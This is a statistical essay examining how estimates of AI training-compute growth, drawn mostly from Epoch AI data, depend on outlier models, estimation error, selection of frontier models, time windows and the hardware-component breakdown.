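The endpoints alone roughly show that influence. AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero are 61 months apart, so a 300,000-fold increase means a doubling every 3.3 months. With Epoch's current figure for AlphaGo Zero, the increase is only about 1,400-fold, which means a doubling every 5.8 months. But AlphaGo Zero wasn't the only reason for the fast trend. Epoch's table lists 6.6e21 for Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, and the rise from AlexNet to GNMT also implies a doubling about every 3.5 months.

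Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.6 months for 98 models from 2010 to 2022. They attribute the difference from OpenAI's result to OpenAI's small sample and its assumption that all models follow a single trend. They argue that a group of unusually large models, beginning with the first AlphaGo in late 2015, followed a separate trend. This seems a better explanation of the difference than AlphaGo Zero alone, although they are not confident that the two groups are distinct.

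Growth in training compute seemed to have nearly stopped in data that began with AlphaGo Zero instead of ending with it. Lyzhov found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. If GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which came out 31 months earlier, then compute was doubling only about every 53 months. With the current figure for AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 used nearly 480 times as much, and the doubling time over the same interval is 3.5 months.

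Later analyses used more models, which limited the damage, and two of them report results both with and without the AlphaGo pair:

| Fit | With both models | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues: record-setting models, 2016–2022 | doubles every 8.5 months | doubles every 7.5 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024: frontier models, one constant rate since 2010 | 5.3x a year | 5.3x a year |
| Epoch AI, 2024: frontier models, rate after a slowdown around 2018 | 3.3x a year | 4.2x a year |

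The first row covers only models that used more compute than any before them. There are at most nine, so one or two can change the result a great deal. The paper's text gives the slower result as a doubling time of one year, but its table gives 8.5 months. Leaving out the pair also raises the share of variation that the fitted line explains from 66% to 93%.

Epoch's 2024 analysis defines frontier models as those in the top 10 by compute when they came out. Including AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master barely changes a single growth rate fitted to 2010 to 2024, because they are near the middle of the period and raise the whole line without tilting it much. The third row allows the growth rate to change once, with the two parts of the line meeting at the break. The AlphaGo models come just before the break and pull the meeting point up, so the second part starts higher and rises more slowly. The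 difference between 3.3x and 4.2x a year compounds to a factor of about 3.3 after five years. When Epoch let the line jump at the break, the two rates were closer, at 4.4x and 4.8x.

Epoch preferred the results without the pair because game-playing systems trained in this way, in its view, are not typical of modern machine learning. Its later study of Chinese models also left them out. There is much less reason to exclude them under the current figures, which would place AlphaGo Zero only fifth in the table at its release, with about a tenth of GNMT's compute. A researcher who repeats the 2024 analysis on the current table may find that including the pair makes little difference.

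## How errors in single estimates affect growth rates and doubling times

The AlphaGo models could distort early trends because those trends rested on few data points, but current growth rates usually come from many more. Epoch AI fitted a line to 428 notable models since 2010 and found that training compute grew 4.7x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. At that rate it doubles every 5.4 months (5.0 to 5.7 across the interval). The headline on Epoch AI's page reporting the fit gives 4.4x a year, perhaps from an earlier version. That is inside the interval, but over ten years the total growth implied by the two rates differs by a factor of 1.9.

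The analysis assumes that the compute estimates are neither too high nor too low on average. How much an error matters depends on whether other estimates share it, whether it changes over time and how many models are in the fit.

### How the fit works

Growth at a constant rate is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the fit is a linear regression of log compute on publication date:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × date + residual

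growth per year = 10ᵇ

The residual is the model's distance above or below the line. The best-fitting slope is

b = Σ (date − mean date) × log₁₀(compute) ÷ Σ (date − mean date)²

An error in one model's compute changes the slope in proportion to how far the model's date is from the mean date. In this dataset, the mean is around mid-2020 and the standard deviation is about 3.5 years. Grok 4 came out about five years after the mean, so it has more influence than most models. But even if its figure were ten times too high (an error of 1 on the log scale), the slope would be too steep by only 5 ÷ (428 × 3.5²), or about 0.001. Correcting the figure would lower the growth rate from 4.70x to 4.69x a year.

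The width of the interval depends on the scatter around the line:

standard error of b ≈ standard deviation of residuals ÷ (standard deviation of dates × √number of models)

Epoch AI reports an R² of 0.60, so the line accounts for 60% of the variation in log compute. The R², the slope and the number of models are enough to reconstruct the published interval. They give a standard error of 0.027 and an interval of 4.25x to 5.2x. The published interval therefore reflects only scatter around the line and doesn't account for the confidence labels or bias.

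### Independent errors

If each estimate has its own error and the errors have no common direction, the slope stays the same on average. The errors add to the scatter, which widens the interval, but the published interval already includes that effect.

Converting the labels to the same units as the scatter shows how much of it could be estimation error. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. A factor of 3 is 0.477 orders of magnitude, so a Confident label implies a standard deviation of 0.477 ÷ 1.645, or 0.29 orders of magnitude. The table compares the resulting variances with the mean squared errors in a 2024 report by Epoch AI, which measure how far models fell from lines fitted without those models.

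| Label | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Variance | Share of scatter, notable models (3.27) | Share of scatter, top 10 (0.53 to 0.74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 | 0.08 | 3% | 11–16% |
| Likely | 0.61 | 0.37 | 11% | 50–70% |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 0.82 | 25% | 111–155% |

The lower scatter figure for the top 10 excludes the two AlphaGo models, which the higher figure includes. The report doesn't state the units of these errors, but they are almost certainly base-10 logarithms. If they were natural logarithms, the report's interval for notable models would imply that publication dates have a standard deviation of only 1.5 years, though the models span more than 14 years. Base 10 implies about 3.4 years, close to the actual spread.

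Most of the scatter among notable models reflects real differences in training compute. Epoch AI's table lists two language models from the same day in September 2016, one at 6.6e21 FLOP and the other at 7.5e15, almost a million times less. Estimation error is small compared with differences like that. Even if every record were labelled Speculative, replacing them all with exact figures would narrow the growth-rate interval only from 4.25x to 5.2x to about 4.3x to 5.1x, assuming the same scatter as in 2024.

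Sevilla and colleagues explicitly allowed for estimation error in 2022. They refitted their line to 1,000 random resamples of the models (bootstrapping) and multiplied each estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2. They chose that range because it matched the differences they had found between the two estimation methods for a few papers. The added noise has a variance of only 0.03, less than half of what a Confident label implies. If the scatter has a variance of around 3, this noise would widen the interval by about half a percent. Adding it also counts estimation error twice, since the data already contain the real errors.

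### Why the Speculative range is wider than the frontier's scatter

The last row of the table looks impossible. If the errors were independent of the true values, they would be one part of the scatter and couldn't be larger than the total scatter.

One explanation is that many frontier records have labels more certain than Speculative. Up to about 60% of the top 10 models could be Speculative, and the rest Confident, without the scatter exceeding 0.53, but only if real differences between models added nothing to it. The Speculative range may also be too wide, as it seems to be for GPT-4. Epoch AI had not yet given the labels numerical intervals when it collected the data for the 2024 report. The top-10 filter reduces the scatter too, because a model whose compute is badly underestimated drops out of the top 10.

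The most important explanation for the growth rate is that the estimates may lie closer to the trend than the true values do. When inputs are missing, Epoch AI fills some of them in from comparable models of the same period. In the extreme case, an estimator who knew only a model's release date would put it on the trend line, where it would add no scatter even if the true figure were 30 times higher or lower. Statisticians call this Berkson error. It doesn't bias the slope as long as the guesses are right on average, but it makes the fit look more certain than it is, because a guess based on other models counts as a new observation.

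### Shared bias

If every estimate were twice the true value, every point would move up by 0.30 on the log scale. The trend line would move up by the same amount, so the growth rate and doubling time would not change. The same would happen if an estimator assumed 40% utilization for every model when the real value was always 30%, which would make every estimate a third too high.

A bias shared by all the estimates changes the date at which the trend reaches a given level. At growth of 4.7x a year, estimates that are all double the true values put that date one doubling time, or 5.4 months, too early. If they are all triple the true values, the date is 8.5 months too early.

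A wrong assumption rarely affects the same share of models in every period. If developers start publishing fewer token counts, estimators must estimate compute from hardware more often, so a wrong utilization value affects a larger share of recent models than of older ones. The average bias then changes over time, which changes the estimated growth rate.

### Bias that drifts

When a bias grows or shrinks steadily on the log scale,

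measured growth = true growth × (final bias ÷ initial bias)^(1 ÷ years)

Suppose the estimates drift steadily from accurate at the start of the period to three times too high at the end. Over 14 years, that multiplies measured annual growth by 3^(1/14), an increase of about 8%, so true growth of 4.7x a year would look like 5.1x. Over five years, the same drift raises measured growth by 25%, to 5.9x a year, and the doubling time appears to be 4.7 months instead of 5.4. A sudden change can distort measured growth more than a gradual one. If the estimates became three times too high halfway through a 14-year period with evenly spaced models, measured growth would be about 12% too high.

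Adding more models with the same drift doesn't help. It narrows the interval around the wrong growth rate.

Changes in utilization could cause drift. In a breakdown of the growth in frontier models' training compute since 2018, Epoch AI found that utilization rose by about 1.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x. Hardware-based estimates that assumed the same utilization for every year would miss this rise, and a true compute growth rate of 4.6x a year would appear to be 4.2x. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from only 22 models, and some of the utilization figures may be back-calculated, like Llama 2-70B's.

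Estimates that leave out synthetic data generation can also understate growth in the total computation behind a model, if developers generate more of this data each year.

### Picking the largest models

A frontier trend uses only the models with the highest estimates. Some of these are there because they really used the most compute, and others because their estimates are too high. The selection therefore favours overestimates. If the errors are independent and both they and the true values are normally distributed on the log scale, the expected error is

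expected overestimate (log scale) = distance above average × error variance ÷ total variance

Sevilla and colleagues found that large-scale models used about 100 times as much compute as ordinary notable ones, a difference of 2 on the base-10 log scale. With a total variance of 3.27, estimates would overstate such a model's compute by 13% on average if their error matched a Confident label, by a factor of 1.7 if it matched Likely, and by a factor of 3.2 if it matched Speculative.

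If the quality of the estimates stays constant, the overestimate does too, and it raises the trend line without changing its slope. If the estimates get worse over time, the trend becomes too steep. A gradual move from Confident to Speculative estimates would multiply the overestimate by 2.8. That would raise measured growth by about 8% a year if the move took 14 years and 23% a year if it took five, nearly the same as the threefold drift above. These figures probably overstate the problem, since an estimator who already pulls uncertain figures towards typical values has removed some of the bias.

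The effect should be strongest when the fit includes only the largest models, but Epoch AI's results show no sign that a stricter cut-off steepens the trend. Epoch AI repeated its 2010–2024 frontier fit for every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, and growth stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year, with 5.32x for the top 5 and 5.43x for the top 20. However, the data end in May 2024, and developers have disclosed less about some of their largest models since then.

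### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

A growth rate calculated from two models depends much more on each estimate. GPT-3, from May 2020, has a figure of 3.1e23 FLOP, and Grok 4, from July 2025, has a much less certain 5.0e26. The interval between them is 5.115 years, so

growth per year = (5.0e26 ÷ 3.1e23)^(1 ÷ 5.115) ≈ 4.2x

If the Grok 4 figure is wrong by a factor k, the growth rate is wrong by a factor of k^(1 ÷ 5.115). The table treats GPT-3's figure as exact.

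| Error in Grok 4's figure, either way | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
| 3x | 3.4x to 5.3x | 5.0 to 6.8 months |
| 10x | 2.7x to 6.6x | 4.4 to 8.4 months |
| 31x | 2.2x to 8.3x | 3.9 to 10.8 months |

A tenfold error in one estimate changes the growth rate calculated from two models by more than half, but it changes the rate fitted to 428 models by about 0.2%. The two models are far enough apart in time that training compute would still have more than doubled each year even if the Grok 4 figure were 31 times too high.

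The same errors affect growth rates more over shorter intervals. Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 at 4x and 5x a year and got 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP for the date of GPT-4's release. It took this as support for those rates because its estimate for GPT-4 was 2e25 FLOP. But the two models came out only 2.8 years apart. If the GPT-4 estimate could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction, growth between the two models could have been anywhere from 1.3x to 15x a year. If it could be off by a factor of 3, the range is 3.0x to 6.7x. The match is therefore good evidence for those rates only if the GPT-4 estimate is much more accurate than its label implies.

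### Time windows and the choice of models

The choice of period and models often changes the growth rate more than plausible errors in the estimates do. These results all come from the 2024 report by Epoch AI:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Notable | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2x | 2.7x to 3.8x |
| Notable | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x |
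| Top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Top 10 | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9x | 5.9x to 8.0x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

Ending the data in June 2020 lowers the growth rate for notable models but raises it for the top 10. The 9.5x rate for language models probably reflects a field catching up from a low start, since growth slowed to 5.0x once the largest language models reached the overall frontier. The same data gave 3.7x a year for 2010 to 2024, instead of 5.3x, when the frontier was defined by an older rule that selected models unusually large for their time. An error in the estimates would have to drift by a factor of about 170 over the period to make that much difference.

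The interval of 1.5x to 11.8x for the most recent period corresponds to doubling times of 3.4 to 20 months. Better compute estimates would hardly narrow it. Even if all the records were Speculative, replacing them with exact values would still leave an interval of about 1.7x to 10x. The interval is wide because the window covers only 27 months, and over so short a time ordinary differences in model size can look like rapid growth or almost none. Adding models narrows the interval slowly, because its width falls with the square root of their number. Lengthening the window helps more: if models come out at a steady rate, doubling its length makes the interval nearly three times narrower on the log scale.

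Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives the latest frontier growth rate as 5x a year since 2020 for language models in the top 5, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is 4x to 6x a year, or doubling times of 4.6 to 6.0 months. The central rate agrees with the two-point calculation if Grok 4's figure is off by less than a factor of 3.

The trend seems to end in 2025, the year of Grok 4, and probably doesn't run to November 2026 despite the November update. The dashboard puts the total increase at about 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at 5x a year. The rate also may not apply to the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* notes that the compute of state-of-the-art models had grown more slowly than one might have expected a year earlier.

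### Is the breakdown by hardware an independent check?

Training compute grows when developers use more chips, faster chips or longer training runs. Epoch AI measured each of these for 63 models that had been in the top 10 since 2018, leaving out models fine-tuned from earlier ones. The ranges here are 80% intervals:

| Component | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
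| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |
| Product of all three, where known | 4.27x | 3.58x to 4.93x |
| Recorded training compute | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x |

On a log scale, the number of chips accounts for about 41% of the growth in training compute, training time for 33% and chip speed for 27%. Multiplying the growth rates of the three gives only 3.6x a year, compared with 4.17x for recorded compute. These rates come from different sets of models, because the database often has one of the figures but not the others. For models with all three figures, the product of the three grows at 4.27x a year, close to the rate for recorded compute.

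This agreement is partly automatic, because the hardware-time method calculates the recorded compute by multiplying the same three numbers by utilization. If utilization has no trend, the two growth rates have to match for those models, even if the chip counts are badly wrong. Only models whose compute comes from operation counting or directly from the developer provide an independent check, and the published comparison doesn't separate them from the rest.

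The components also depend on assumptions. When the number format is unknown, Epoch AI generally assumes the fastest 16-bit speed that the chip supports. If some early developers used slower 32-bit arithmetic, the estimates of their chip speeds, and any compute estimates based on them, are too high. The estimated growth in both would then be too low, and the comparison wouldn't reveal the error. Starting the data in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4x to 1.6x a year.

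The comparison isn't very sensitive either. Epoch AI found no significant difference between the growth rates of the product and the recorded compute, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 0.7. A difference of 0.7 on a rate of 4.17x is about 17% a year, which would compound to a factor of 2.5 over six years. The comparison can therefore rule out a very large drift in models with independent compute figures, but it could easily miss one as large as the threefold example.

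Breaking growth into its components is more useful for judging whether the trend can continue. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models had grown 1.4x a year since 2020. It argued that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that runs would reach this limit around 2027. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts overall growth since 2020 at 4.8x a year. If training time stopped growing and the other components continued as before, overall growth would fall to about 3.4x a year, or a doubling every 6.8 months.
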